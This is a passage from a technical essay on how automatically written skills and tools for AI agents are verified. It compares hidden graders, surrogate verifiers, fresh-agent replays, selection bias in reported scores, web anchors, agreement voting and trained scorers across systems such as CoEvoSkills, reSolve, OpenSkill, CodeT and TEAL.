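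Zhang and colleagues have good evidence against the suspicion that most of the improvement came from the grader. When they ran the loop without the surrogate, the generator sent each skill straight to the grader, learned only whether it had passed, and could revise up to five times. The pass rate was 41.1%. An agent given only the background documents, with no skill-writing loop, reached 42.4% (48.6% in another version of the paper). Verdicts from a perfectly reliable grader therefore brought no gain over reading the documents. The natural explanation is that a verdict doesn't tell the agent what to change, which is the reason ReCreate's designers give for the weakness of scores in general.

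These are single runs, and the difference between 41.1% and 42.4% is about one task. But noise can't plausibly explain the 30-point gap between the full system and the version without a surrogate. The surrogate clearly helped a great deal when a grader was there to correct it. The documents seem to have helped too, since they alone raised the score about 12 points over the no-skill condition.

But the experiments leave out the combination that matters most in deployment:

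| Pass rate (%), all with background documents | Without surrogate | With surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Without hidden grader | 42.4 | not reported |
| With hidden grader | 41.1 | 71.1 |

The missing figure could be anywhere in a wide range. If the surrogate's diagnoses account for nearly all of the gain, it might be close to 71%. But the grader and the surrogate might depend on each other. The grader's verdict may be very useful to a surrogate that can turn it into stricter tests, even though it is of little use to a generator that can't tell what to fix. In that case neither would achieve much alone, so the failure of the grader-only version doesn't show whether the surrogate could do without the grader.

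The counts of grader rounds give some indirect evidence. No grader verdict has influenced a skill before its first submission, so that submission is what a loop without a grader would have delivered. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 2.4 grader rounds per task over 86 tasks, with a limit of five. At that average, at most about two thirds of the tasks can have ended at the first submission, and the true share may be much lower. The average also implies roughly 206 submissions, of which at most 76 passed, because ten tasks never reached a perfect grader score. The grader therefore rejected more than six in ten of the skills that had passed all the surrogate's tests. This isn't a proper false-pass rate, because hard tasks return to the grader repeatedly and some failures may come from the fresh run. It still suggests that a surrogate's first "pass" should be given little trust on tasks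 like these.

The skill-creator condition comes closest to the missing experiment. The agent wrote its own test cases, ran and graded them, and revised the skill at least three times, all without a hidden grader. It scored 34.1%. The low score could be due to the lack of an isolated surrogate to grade the work, the ban on solving the task during the authoring session, or the requirement to write general domain knowledge instead of step-by-step solutions. It therefore isn't clear evidence against self-made checks.

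Researchers could test the surrogate directly by taking each skill as it stood when the surrogate first accepted it, ignoring the grader's verdict, and measuring the skill's pass rate over several fresh runs. CoEvoSkills already produces these versions on the way to its final ones. Until somebody reports that pass rate, CoEvoSkills' 71.1% applies only to settings where a trusted party will accept or reject a handful of submissions without explaining why. Such settings exist, for example when a client's system only reports whether it accepted a file, but they are not the usual case in an office.

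### Comparing a substitute check with the real one

A different project ran a comparison much closer to the one that CoEvoSkills lacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, ran one skill-writing loop twice, first with the best available measure of success and then with a check that the system had built for itself. They call the second version Double Ratchet. If *B* is the score on held-out tasks before any skills, *O* the score after the loop with the real measure and *D* the score after the loop with the substitute, the share of the gain that survives is

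(*D* − *B*)/(*O* − *B*).

If a score rose from 50 to 60 with the real measure and from 50 to 59 with the substitute, the share would be 90%. Across three kinds of work, Double Ratchet kept between 88% and 110% of the gain. A figure above 100% means the agent did better with the substitute than with the real measure, which is possible by chance. Two of these kinds of work, short Python functions and database queries, have exact tests. The third, report writing, has only an imperfect scoring rubric, so matching the rubric is weaker evidence.

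Double Ratchet builds its check from small detectors. Each looks for one kind of fault and returns one of three verdicts: fault found, no fault found, or an abstention. A separate check, which never changes, covers basic structure, such as whether code parses. The system combines detectors with "and", "or" and voting rules, and it rates a combination *e* by

*S*(*e*) = *A*_dev(*e*) · *A*_train(*e*)^*w* − *λC*(*e*).

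*A*_dev is the combination's agreement with pass/fail labels on ten tasks that have reference answers, and *A*_train is its agreement with the majority of detectors on a large set of unlabelled outputs. *C* is the combination's size, and *w* and *λ* are small constants. The first term rewards agreement with known answers, and the second penalises a combination that fits those ten tasks but behaves erratically on other outputs.

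This approach could prevent the problem in round 5 of the exoplanet run. A new detector must flag at least half of the failures that prompted it and none of the outputs known to be good. The system later retires the detector if it doesn't improve the combined check. CoEvoSkills has no comparable step. Its surrogate's comparison with an inaccurate estimate could have failed such an entry test if someone had a few correct periods to try it on. Ten reference answers are not much to ask for, and a manager who can't write a full test suite could often supply them.

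Even this comparison still relies partly on ground truth. The self-made check grades the tasks the agent learns from, but the skill loop also rolls back changes that lower the library's score on a locked test set, which uses the real measure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues state that no loop reads this set, which is hard to reconcile with using it for rollback. In a deployment without trusted tests, rollback would also have to rely on the substitute check.

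## Re-running the finished skill with a fresh agent

A pass during development means only that one run succeeded, even if the hidden grader marks every run correctly. The next agent reads the same files but chooses its own commands, and it may go wrong where the first agent didn't. Anyone deciding whether to keep a skill needs to know how often agents succeed with it.

A pass is even weaker evidence when it took several attempts to get. Suppose an agent solves a task 30% of the time without help, and a revision loop gives it a skill that makes no difference. The loop runs the task, rewords the skill after each failure and stops at the first pass. The chance of at least one pass in five attempts is

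1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.83.

So five times out of six, the loop ends with a skill that seems to work, but agents that use that skill later will succeed only 30% of the time.

### How much of a pass is luck

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which should make a model's output repeatable.

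They report two measures besides the average. For a task with *c* passes in *m* runs,

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*) and pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The first estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the second the chance that all of them do. One agent solved 34.4% of issues per attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five.

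If every issue had a 34.4% chance of success, the agent would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts. The real figure is much lower because the agent solves some issues almost every time and almost never solves others. Luck matters most for the issues in between. If an unaided agent never solves a task, one success with a new skill is fairly strong evidence that the skill helped.

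*Evolve Where It Matters* measures the effect of luck on skills. It presents SkillPlumber, in which a judge model labels each instruction in a skill as followed, not followed or not applicable in a given run. A "fail" alone doesn't show whether an instruction was wrong and needs correcting, or was sound but ignored by the agent and may only need clearer wording.

GPT-5.5 wrote an initial skill for each of 87 SkillsBench tasks, and 52 of these skills failed on their first run. SkillPlumber and two other methods could then revise each failed skill up to five times, stopping at the first pass. Afterwards, new agents ran every final skill three more times:

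| Method | Tasks passed during revision | Average tasks passed per replay | Share of original passes that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial skill, unchanged | 0 | 7.0 | – |
| SkillRevise | 17 | 7.3 | 41.2% |
| CoEvoSkills, adapted | 17 | 13.0 | 76.5% |
| SkillPlumber | 24 | 22.0 | 86.1% |

Agents using the unchanged skills had failed all 52 tasks but passed seven on average when they tried again, so some of the first failures were bad luck. SkillRevise appeared to have repaired 17 tasks, but when re-run, its skills did hardly better than the unchanged ones. SkillPlumber's improvement held up much better, though it was 15 tasks per run rather than 24. CoEvoSkills ran without the background documents it normally uses, so its row doesn't show how the original system performs.

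All of SkillRevise's original passes came from fresh runs. A fresh agent can't use what the author remembers but didn't write down, but it can still pass by luck. Giving the unchanged skills as many chances as the revised ones shows how much luck contributes. The unchanged skills passed about 31 of the 87 tasks in an average run, but over six runs they passed 51 at least once, compared with 59 for SkillPlumber.

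### How reSolve certifies a skill

reSolve, a system from 2026, makes a fresh run part of the development loop. An agent first works on the task and saves what it has learned as a package. reSolve then freezes the package, discards the author's session and starts a new agent in a clean container. The hidden grader marks what the new agent produces, so the author's own answer doesn't count. This catches a package that relies on a file left in the author's workspace or on a step the author took but never recorded.

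A frozen package needs protection because an agent that can read a skill can often edit it too. *EvoClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for skills that agents write from their own runs, copies the skills into new workspaces and computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each file before and after use. It records a violation if the agent has added, deleted or edited a skill. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which freezes skills for robots, stores the hashes with the software version and random seeds, and leaves the author's design notes out of the frozen bundle. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes a tool that gives each test agent a clean context, so that material from one test doesn't affect the next.

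As in CoEvoSkills, the hidden grader shows only whether a package passed, and a surrogate verifier gives feedback for revision. The surrogate writes a new set of tests for each candidate and returns a score and a description of the failures.

The surrogate's scores guide a *beam search*, which develops several candidates at once. reSolve starts with four candidates, keeps the two with the best scores and writes two revised versions of each. It does this for two rounds, so it evaluates at most 12 candidates. The search stops when a candidate gets a full pass. If none does, reSolve keeps the highest-scoring candidate as a fallback but doesn't certify it.

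One successful reproduction is weak evidence that a package works when twelve packages each get a chance to pass. On the task that an agent solves 30% of the time, the probability that at least one of twelve useless packages passes is 1 − 0.7¹², or about 99%. What later agents do with the chosen package is therefore better evidence than that one pass.

### What later agents did with the packages

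reSolve's developers tested it on 86 SkillsBench tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using three new runs per task. The scores are average rewards, so they can include partial credit:

| Condition | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No skill | 30.6 |
| Curated skill | 60.1 |
| Full method | 74.9 |
| Without surrogate ranking | 66.0 |
| One candidate at a time instead of a beam | 59.4 |
| From scratch, without the curated skill | 44.0 |

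The full method includes the human-written package among its starting candidates. Without that package, the evolved skills scored 13.4 points higher than no skill but well below the curated ones. Most of the 74.9% therefore depends on work that people had already done. With the weaker Gemma 4 31B, the score rose from 14.7% without a skill to 36.2% with curated skills and 41.4% with the full method. The developers suggest that a weaker model is worse at diagnosing why a package failed, which would explain the smaller gain from evolution.

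Even after certification, runs of the same package received different rewards on 20 of 85 tasks (23.5%). Most failed runs produced a wrong result without an error message. In a gravitational-wave task, two agents turned the packaged recipe into a single script and passed. A third read the same files, tried several models of the signal, assembled the results by hand and failed. In a scheduling task, the agent made an unnecessary repair after the packaged program had already produced a correct answer.

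Taking more steps didn't prevent this. In 11 of the 14 tasks with both a clean pass and a complete failure, the failed run used more steps. The extra steps may not have caused those failures, since hard situations require more steps, but the scheduling case shows that extra steps can cause a failure.

The remedy found by the search was to leave the reading agent fewer decisions. All 77 evolved packages that reSolve kept contained at least one executable file. The saved programs scored 71.4% when run directly, without an agent to interpret them. Only three tasks had both passes and failures, compared with 21 when an agent read the evolved packages. A package should therefore state which program to run first, and the agent should save that program's output before trying to improve it.

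Even with a fresh agent, re-running a skill on its original task can't show whether the skill is a general program or a stored answer. *SkillEvolBench* (2026) therefore reports replays of old tasks separately from results on new ones.

### Keeping the better of two packages

In the full method, reSolve also compares the evolved package with the curated one for each task and keeps whichever performs better. This is sensible, since evolution sometimes makes a good package worse. But if the same runs are used to choose the package and to report its score, that score will be too high.

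Suppose both packages succeed exactly half the time, and each gets three runs. Reporting either one alone gives 50% on average. The chance that neither gets more than zero, one or two passes is 1/64, 16/64 and 49/64 respectively, so the expected number of passes for the better of the two is

3 − (1 + 16 + 49)/64 ≈ 1.97.

That is 66% of three runs, but whichever package reSolve keeps will still succeed only half the time. This bias does not occur on tasks where both packages always pass or always fail.

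The number of full passes shows how much the rule matters here:

| Condition | Full passes in 258 runs | Tasks with both passes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Curated package | 148 | 22 |
| Evolved package | 169 | 21 |
| Better of the two | 188 | 12 |

Evolution alone added 21 passes over curated skills, and the rule for choosing between packages added another 19, nearly half of the full method's advantage.

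reSolve's developers describe the choice in two ways. One passage presents it as part of the search: the curated package is among the starting candidates, so the fallback should be no worse. But their analysis of the results states that the rule retains the curated *trials* wherever evolution brings no improvement, and that no task lost a passing run. If new agents had run the chosen packages again after the choice, a few of the tasks with mixed results would almost certainly have lost a pass by chance. The choice therefore appears to have used the same runs that the developers report.

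Some of the 19 extra passes are probably real, because three runs give some information about which package is better. As a rough guide to the rest, if both packages had a 50% success rate on 20 of the tasks, the rule would add about nine passes through luck alone. It would also make the results look more consistent, because it selects a package that passed all three runs over one with mixed results. The developers' 95% interval for the gain over curated skills, 9.4 to 20.6 points, doesn't correct for this, because they resampled tasks after the packages had been chosen, which leaves every lucky choice in place.

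The rule also complicates the comparison with the reduced versions of reSolve. The version without a beam scored 59.4%, slightly below the curated skills, so it can't have kept the better set of runs for each task, as the full version did. If the version without surrogate ranking also went without the rule, its 66.0% should be compared with the score of the evolved packages alone. These earned full passes in 65.5% of runs. In the other conditions the average reward is two to three points above the share of full passes, so the evolved packages probably scored about 68%. The surrogate's ranking would then add about two points instead of 8.9.

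The same problem arises whenever someone compares several systems and takes the best result for each task. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes six configurations of a coding agent, each run once on the same 70 tasks. The best configuration solved 44 tasks, and 50 tasks were solved by at least one of the six. Some of those 50 will be there by luck, because a task that every configuration solves half the time has a 98% chance of at least one pass in six runs. With only one run of each configuration on each task, we can't tell how many, so the results don't show that a system able to pick the right configuration would solve six more.

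Repeated selection adds further errors. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models rewrite their own instructions and keep each version that scored better on a small set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. This error comes largely from the choice of questions, whereas reSolve's comes from repeated runs of one task, but in both cases selection favours lucky results.

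A lucky result can also block later improvements. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a system that revises the program around a model. In one series, one unusually high score set the standard for later versions, and the system rejected eight candidates in a row whose scores were within the normal variation. The remedy was to measure each accepted version again before judging the next one. In another series, three accepted versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the system selected them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again.

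reSolve could remove the bias in the same way. It could use the existing runs to choose a package for each task, then report three new runs of the chosen package. That would take 258 more runs, with no further writing or searching.

Three new runs per task can give a useful average over 86 tasks, but they are too few to judge any one skill reliably. On a task the agent passes 30% of the time without a skill, a useless skill would pass all three runs only 2.7% of the time, so three runs would usually catch it, but a skill that works 70% of the time would pass all three about a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a skill succeeds at least 90% of the time, an evaluator would need 29 passes in a row.

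## Checking when no grader answers at all

CoEvoSkills and reSolve both depend on a hidden grader to reject bad work. If nobody can grade the task, the evidence must come from outside the session that wrote the artifact. An agent can look up facts outside the model, see whether independent attempts agree, or compare its work with and without the artifact. None of these checks proves that a result is right, and each misses a different kind of mistake.

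### Facts from outside the model

*OpenSkill* (Yan, Song et al., 2026) describes a system that starts with only a task's instruction and files and searches the web for everything else. It runs two searches. One gathers material for writing skills, such as function signatures, working examples and common pitfalls, which a planning model divides into one to four skills. The other looks only for *anchors*, facts that a test can check a result against. An anchor may be a value that someone can work out by hand for a small, well-known input, a property of a dataset such as its row count, a way to get the same result with a different tool, or a reference program with published inputs and outputs.

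As in CoEvoSkills, a separate session writes the tests without seeing how the author produced the output. The tests contain up to 60 exact assertions, with expected values taken from the anchors or recomputed from the input files. An ordinary program runs the assertions and counts the passes.

Some researchers worked on both projects. OpenSkill's important addition is the anchors. In the exoplanet run, anchors might have given the surrogate a better reference than its own estimate, such as another star with a well-established period on which to test the agent's method.

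When a test fails, a small model reads the failed assertions and classifies the cause as a bug or a knowledge gap. The author can fix a bug, such as a wrong variable or an off-by-one error, without new information, so OpenSkill skips the search and returns only the test report. For a knowledge gap, such as which parameter value is standard in the field, OpenSkill runs another search and adds the result to the report. It allows three such searches per task. After at most three repairs, OpenSkill keeps the latest version, even if an earlier one passed more tests.

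SkillsBench is public, so a web search could turn up the answers. OpenSkill removes the benchmark's name and its spelling variants from every query, but this is a weak filter, since a task's distinctive wording might still lead to the same pages. Yan and colleagues audited the code, containers, logs and prompts and found no access to the hidden tests, but they don't describe checking the pages that the research agent read. They also write in the audit that a single pass/fail bit from the hidden tests prompts the verifier to write deeper tests, although they state elsewhere that the loop never calls the hidden grader. The sentence about the pass/fail bit may be left over from CoEvoSkills, which works that way. If it is accurate, OpenSkill did get some feedback from a grader.

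With Claude Opus 4.6, the pass rate on SkillsBench rose from 25.5% with no skill to 43.6%. With GPT-5.2, it rose from 25.0% to 42.1%. Curated skills reached 44.5% with Opus and 44.8% with GPT-5.2, and the best other automated method reached 34.7% and 33.3%. The gains were uneven. With Opus, the pass rate on health tasks rose from 24.8% to 69.6%, while the rate on manufacturing tasks stayed at zero, although agents with curated skills passed 46.7% of them.

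These figures come from a setup close to one that the CoEvoSkills experiments didn't test, in which the surrogate has background documents but there is no hidden grader. With Opus in Claude Code, OpenSkill scored 18 points above its no-skill baseline, and CoEvoSkills scored 40 points above its own. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different sets of tasks and their baselines differ by five points, but it suggests that CoEvoSkills would have scored well below 71% without its grader.

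To find out which parts of OpenSkill matter, Yan and colleagues removed them one at a time on SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning with tasks such as working out which player is a spy. They used Opus 4.6:

| Condition | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No skill | 81.6 |
| Skill from the model's own knowledge | 74.5 |
| With web search only | 80.6 |
| With self-made tests only | 80.8 |
| With both | 82.7 |

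Search and tests each added about six points to the score of a skill written without them. But that skill had lowered the agent's score by seven points, so most of the gain from the two components offset that loss. Only the full system beat the agent with no skill, by 1.1 points. SocialMaze is also a poor test of web search, because the answer depends on what the players say and there is little to look up. Repeating the experiment on SkillsBench, where the full system helped much more, would be more informative.

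Anchors work if the relevant facts are public, correct and specific enough to rule out wrong answers. For example, a test that market shares add up to 100% will catch a missing company but will pass if two companies' shares are swapped. OpenSkill's tests sometimes accepted well-formed files with wrong numbers. A firm's private expenses aren't public, so the web has no anchor for their total.

### Agreement between independent attempts

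If there is nothing to look up, an agent can solve the problem several times and see which answer recurs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, did this with programs and tests together. They had a model write 100 programs for a problem and, in separate samples, up to 500 tests, each an input with its expected output. Many of the programs are wrong and so are many of the tests. CodeT runs every program on every test, groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, and scores each group by

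*f*(*S*) = |*S*ₓ| · |*S*ᵧ|,

where |*S*ₓ| is the number of programs in the group and |*S*ᵧ| the number of tests they pass. It then returns any program from the group with the highest score.

Suppose the problem is to return the square of a number. Programs A and B multiply the number by itself, and program C adds it to itself. The model has written five tests, the last two of them wrong:

| Test | A and B | C |
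|---|---|---|
| *f*(3) = 9 | pass | fail |
| *f*(0) = 0 | pass | pass |
| *f*(2) = 4 | pass | pass |
| *f*(3) = 6 | fail | pass |
| *f*(1) = 2 | fail | pass |
| Score | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

C passes more tests than A or B, so choosing the program with the most passes would select the wrong one. CodeT chooses correctly because it also considers the agreement between A and B.

The method assumes that the model samples its programs and tests independently and that two wrong programs rarely behave alike. The second assumption is plausible for careless mistakes, because there are many ways to make one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, CodeT raised the success rate of a single chosen program from 47.0% to 65.8% with OpenAI's code-davinci-002. This is a large gain without outside information, though at least one of the 100 programs was correct for 92.1% of the problems. The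 rate rose only from 0.7% to 2.1% on the much harder CodeContests problems, where the model wrote few correct programs for agreement to find.

Misunderstandings differ from slips because a model that misreads a sentence once will often misread it the same way again. One HumanEval problem asks for an array to be sorted in ascending order if the "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. Four of the generated programs added up all the values and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552. Three programs added only the first and last values, as intended, and passed 158 tests, but their score was only 474, so CodeT returned a wrong program. With code-cushman-001, a weaker model, Chen and colleagues found 53 problems for which the model had written a correct program that CodeT didn't rank first. They attributed about 80% of these to the model misunderstanding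 the description.

More attempts don't solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose a model misreads a question in 60% of attempts, always in the same way. A majority vote then picks the misreading 68% of the time with five attempts and 85% of the time with 25, so the user has less reason to trust the agreement even though it looks stronger.

One partial remedy is to have another model write the tests. When code-davinci-002 wrote the tests for CodeGen, a weaker model, CodeGen's success rate on HumanEval rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. Some of that gain must come from the tests being better, and different models can also make the same mistakes. The other partial remedy is to look at the runner-up. Scores of 552 and 474 are close, which hints that the description has two readings. The agent could settle which one is meant with a single question, by finding an array that the two groups sort differently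 and asking the user which result is right.

Researchers still use CodeT as a baseline. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) compares a newer method with it, but cuts the number of test samples per problem from 100 to 20 on LiveCodeBench, where tests for the longer problems take a lot of compute to generate. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) runs generated tests against generated programs and uses the same kind of agreement to discard tests that appear invalid. That would help a system like CoEvoSkills, in which one mistaken assertion can hold up a correct skill, but it would not catch a mistake that the programs and the tests share.

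*TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) uses agreement among programs to build a tool library. For each question in a stream, a model writes 15 short programs: five that import functions from the library, five that create a new function, and five that do neither. TroVE discards the programs that crash and takes the most common answer among the rest. From the programs that gave that answer, it selects the one with the fewest operations and adds any new function it defines to the library. Every 200 questions, TroVE removes functions with fewer than ½ log₁₀ *n* uses, where *n* is the number of questions so far. Up to 10,000 questions, these are the functions that the model has used at most once.

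With CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, TroVE raised accuracy from 9% to 18% on HiTab, a set of questions about tables with nested headings, and from 43% to 47% on TabMWP, which has simpler tables. Each figure is the best of five runs, so all are probably somewhat high. TroVE's library for TabMWP had ten functions, while a version that wrote new functions for every question and never shared them produced 3,175. Small libraries of named functions also make solutions easier for people to check, which matters if a person is the only grader available. In one study, people checked TroVE's solutions 31% faster and 13% more accurately than those of the comparison methods.

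The vote in TroVE is on the answer, so it supports the function only indirectly. A date parser that works only on American invoices could win the vote and enter the library. The later count of uses wouldn't remove it, because the count can't distinguish a faulty function that is used often from a good one.

### Runs with and without the artifact

To judge the artifact itself, an agent can attempt the same tasks with and without it. This is straightforward if somebody can mark both attempts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGen*, count a *repair* when the agent fails a task without the skill and passes with it, and a *regression* when the reverse happens. The estimated effect of a skill *s* on *m* tasks is

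Δ̂(*s*) = (*n*₀₁ − *n*₁₀)/*m*,

where *n*₀₁ is the number of repairs and *n*₁₀ the number of regressions. The average pass rate gives the same net figure, but the separate counts show whether a skill with no overall effect did nothing or fixed five tasks and broke five others.

SkillGen writes the skill from the agent's own earlier runs. It matches each failed run with the most similar successful one and looks for a step the failed run left out, such as checking an intermediate result. It then tests the skill on a set of verification tasks, revises it over several rounds and keeps the version with the most net repairs. If that version falls short of a threshold, SkillGen deploys no skill. Keeping the best version was important because by the eighth round, the latest version was on average 3.1 points worse than no skill on the verification tasks, while the best version so far was 8.1 points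 better.

Selection raises the second of those numbers, but Ma and colleagues also tested the final skills on held-out tasks. Scores improved in 50 of 80 combinations of model and benchmark, stayed the same in 25 and fell in five. A threshold for deployment should be well above the minimum of one net repair. On 20 tasks that an agent passes half the time, a useless skill will show at least one net repair by luck in 44% of trials.

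SkillGen needs verdicts from tests or a model judge on its verification tasks, though not on later tasks. Without any verdicts, a comparison shows only that an answer changed, and the change could be a repair or a regression.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics*, work without any verdicts on whether answers are right. A data lake is a large store of tables, documents and raw files, often with no catalogue. To check an agent's answer about it, an expert would first have to find, clean and join the same files as the agent. Their system, TEAL, builds a library of tools and instructions for an agent called the Worker, which has a limited number of steps per question.

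TEAL takes its training questions in batches of five. The Worker attempts a batch with the current library (stage 0), and TEAL records which tools it used and where it took many steps without a tool. On the first batch and every fourth one after that, an Explorer agent then inspects the lake without seeing any questions and proposes tools that would serve many of them, such as a search over a prebuilt catalogue of files and columns (stage 1). A Critic reads the records of the Worker's runs and proposes new tools, corrections to existing ones, or clearer advice about useful tools that the Worker ignored (stage 2). Another agent writes the code and checks it with unit tests. A Skill Writer updates the instructions (stage 3), and the Worker reruns the questions that prompted each change (stage 4).

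A rerun has to pass three checks. First, the Worker must call the changed tool. If it doesn't, the Skill Writer improves the instructions and the Worker tries again. Second, the Worker must still finish the question, taking at most two more steps than before or 20% more, whichever is larger. Third, if the answer has changed, an Analyst compares the two records and judges which answer has better support, for instance whether the value came from a tool or the Worker merely asserted it. The rerun fails this check only if the evidence favours the old answer. TEAL keeps a change if at least one rerun passes all three checks, and otherwise reverts it after one attempt at repair.

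This rule is lenient because it counts inconclusive evidence in favour of the change. If the answer stays the same, the rule doesn't check whether it is right, so a tool that reaches the same wrong answer faster will pass. The rule also keeps a change that helps with one question even if it hurts with another, which SkillGen would count as a regression. A wrong number from a faulty tool also meets the Analyst's standard, because it still came from a tool.

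Even so, the libraries helped on new questions about the same lakes. Yang and colleagues used 53 test questions from KramaBench, with 1,742 files, and 80 from LakeQA, with 4,180 tables. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 5 and a limit of 15 steps:

| Condition | KramaBench (%) | LakeQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No library | 63.2 | 35.8 |
| ISE | 66.8 | 25.8 |
| TEAL | 72.5 | 57.5 |
| TEAL, synthetic training questions | 72.2 | 56.3 |

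ISE is an earlier method that keeps any tool that runs without an error. On LakeQA, the Worker scored ten points lower with ISE's library than with no library. ISE had kept one tool that scanned the lake line by line after it ran successfully once on a simple search. In the test, 121 of the 126 calls to this tool timed out and used up the Worker's steps. The last row shows that a model can also write the training questions from a few examples, so an agent can build its library before any user asks a question.

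One test question asked for the violent crime rate of Albany County in 2018. With TEAL's library, the Worker found the right table with one search of the catalogue, read the figure with one query and finished within four steps in all three runs. Without it, the Worker took nine or ten steps and chose the wrong crime table in two runs out of three.

It's less clear how much the three checks contributed. When Yang and colleagues gave TEAL the correct answers during training, it scored 72.7% on KramaBench instead of 72.5%. They conclude that the checks already supply the feedback the answers would have provided. But they didn't test TEAL without the verification stage. If the Explorer and the Critic mostly propose good tools, the score would be about the same whether TEAL checked them well, badly or not at all. The comparison with ISE doesn't isolate the effect of the checks either, because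 ISE also comes up with tools differently.

A tight step limit makes it easier to tell useful tools from useless ones. With a generous limit, the Worker can answer most questions by hand, so reruns look similar whether or not a tool is useful. With a tight limit, a tool that saves five steps can determine whether the Worker reaches an answer. On LakeQA, a library that TEAL built under a 20-step limit scored 68.3% when the Worker later had 30 steps. A library built under the 30-step limit scored 64.2%, and the Worker scored 59.6% without a library. When no verdicts are available, it therefore helps to test tools on tasks that are hard to finish without them.

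### Which evidence suits which task

Outside facts are the best choice when a task applies a public method or uses public data. In SkillsBench, for example, agents failed the flood-risk task because they lacked a published standard that a search could have found. Outside facts can also come from private records. If a manager wants last month's expenses reconciled, the total can be compared with the bank statement, and if the two disagree, the total is wrong or needs explaining.

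Agreement works well for short, self-contained problems whose answers a program can compare exactly, such as a calculation or a database query. It removes occasional mistakes but doesn't help when the model consistently misreads an instruction. It is hard to apply to written reports because two good reports will never match word for word.

Comparing runs makes sense for an agent that answers many questions about the same material, because it can reuse a tool often enough to justify the work of building and testing it. The comparison gives good evidence that a tool gets used and saves work, but without verdicts it gives only weak evidence that the answers are right. A sensible system for the expense reports would use reruns to decide whether to keep a receipt reader, and the bank statement to check whether it reads the receipts correctly.

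## Using trained verifiers and model judges

A bank statement can confirm an expense total, but each new kind of task needs its own source of evidence. If people already have thousands of graded runs of similar tasks, they can instead train a model to predict the grade and use that model on tasks that have no grader. This still requires ground truth for the earlier tasks, but not for the current one.

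| Kind of verifier | Input | Output | Training signal | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained scorer | The task and the record of a run | A probability that the run succeeded | Whether the prediction matches the label | Tests that came with earlier tasks |
| Judge model with a rubric | The task, the work and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion, usually with reasons | Often none, though some systems revise the rubric | People who write the rubric or grade development tasks |
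| Test writer trained with a code writer | A problem description | Unit tests | Whether the tests accept correct programs and reject wrong ones | Trusted tests for the training problems |

A general-purpose model can also judge work without special training, as Voyager's critic does. Most of these verifiers judge a run or its result, so to assess a tool or skill, an agent still has to use it on several tasks and have the verifier judge each attempt.

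### Scoring attempts at software repair

Software repair suits trained scorers because public datasets contain many thousands of runs with test results. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model that reads the full record of a repair and answers YES or NO to whether it resolved the issue. The score is

*r* = *P*(YES)/(*P*(YES) + *P*(NO)),

where *P* is the probability the model gives each answer. The labels came from tests that fail before a correct repair and pass after it. Once trained, the scorer needs neither tests nor a sandbox.

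Shum and colleagues had agents attempt each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified 32 times, then selected the attempt with the highest score. The share of issues solved rose from 51.6% for a single attempt to 62.0% with Qwen3-Coder-Flash, and from 67.0% to 74.6% with the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. When they instead selected attempts using Agentless, a method in which a model writes tests that reproduce each bug, the share was 52.6% with Flash and 65.0% with Max. For Max, this was slightly worse than picking an attempt at random.

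The reported measure of the scorer's accuracy is AUC, the probability that a random successful run scores higher than a random failed one. It was 0.783 for Flash and 0.768 for Max; guessing would give 0.5. These figures pool runs across all 500 issues, so part of the scorer's success may come from recognising easy issues, which doesn't help it choose between attempts at the same issue.

A scorer that selects well among several results may still judge a single result poorly. Two early versions of the scorer improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUCs differed by 0.095, and one was three times better calibrated, meaning its scores were closer to the actual success rates. When Shum and colleagues used each version to reward an agent during training, the agent improved steadily with the better-calibrated scorer, while training with the other collapsed. An agent deciding whether to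 keep one new tool also needs calibrated scores. It can't compare the tool with 31 alternatives, so it must know whether a score of 0.9 means that nine in ten such results are right.

The scorer also needs a lot of data. Versions trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes made worse choices as the number of attempts grew, because each extra attempt was another chance for a faulty run to get a high score. An early verifier in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) learned from only 2,636 runs. In Shum and colleagues' comparison, the attempts it chose from Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeded 65.4% of the time, again below the rate for a single attempt. The scorer needs a long context too, because only 12.5% of the records fit into 32,000 tokens, the limit for most earlier scorers of this kind.

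*SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) trained a verifier to write an analysis of the run before giving its verdict, so that the agent has more than a score to work from. GPT-5.5 first compared successful and failed attempts at the same issue and explained the difference. The verifier learned to imitate these explanations and was then trained on other runs, with a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the test results and −1 when it didn't.

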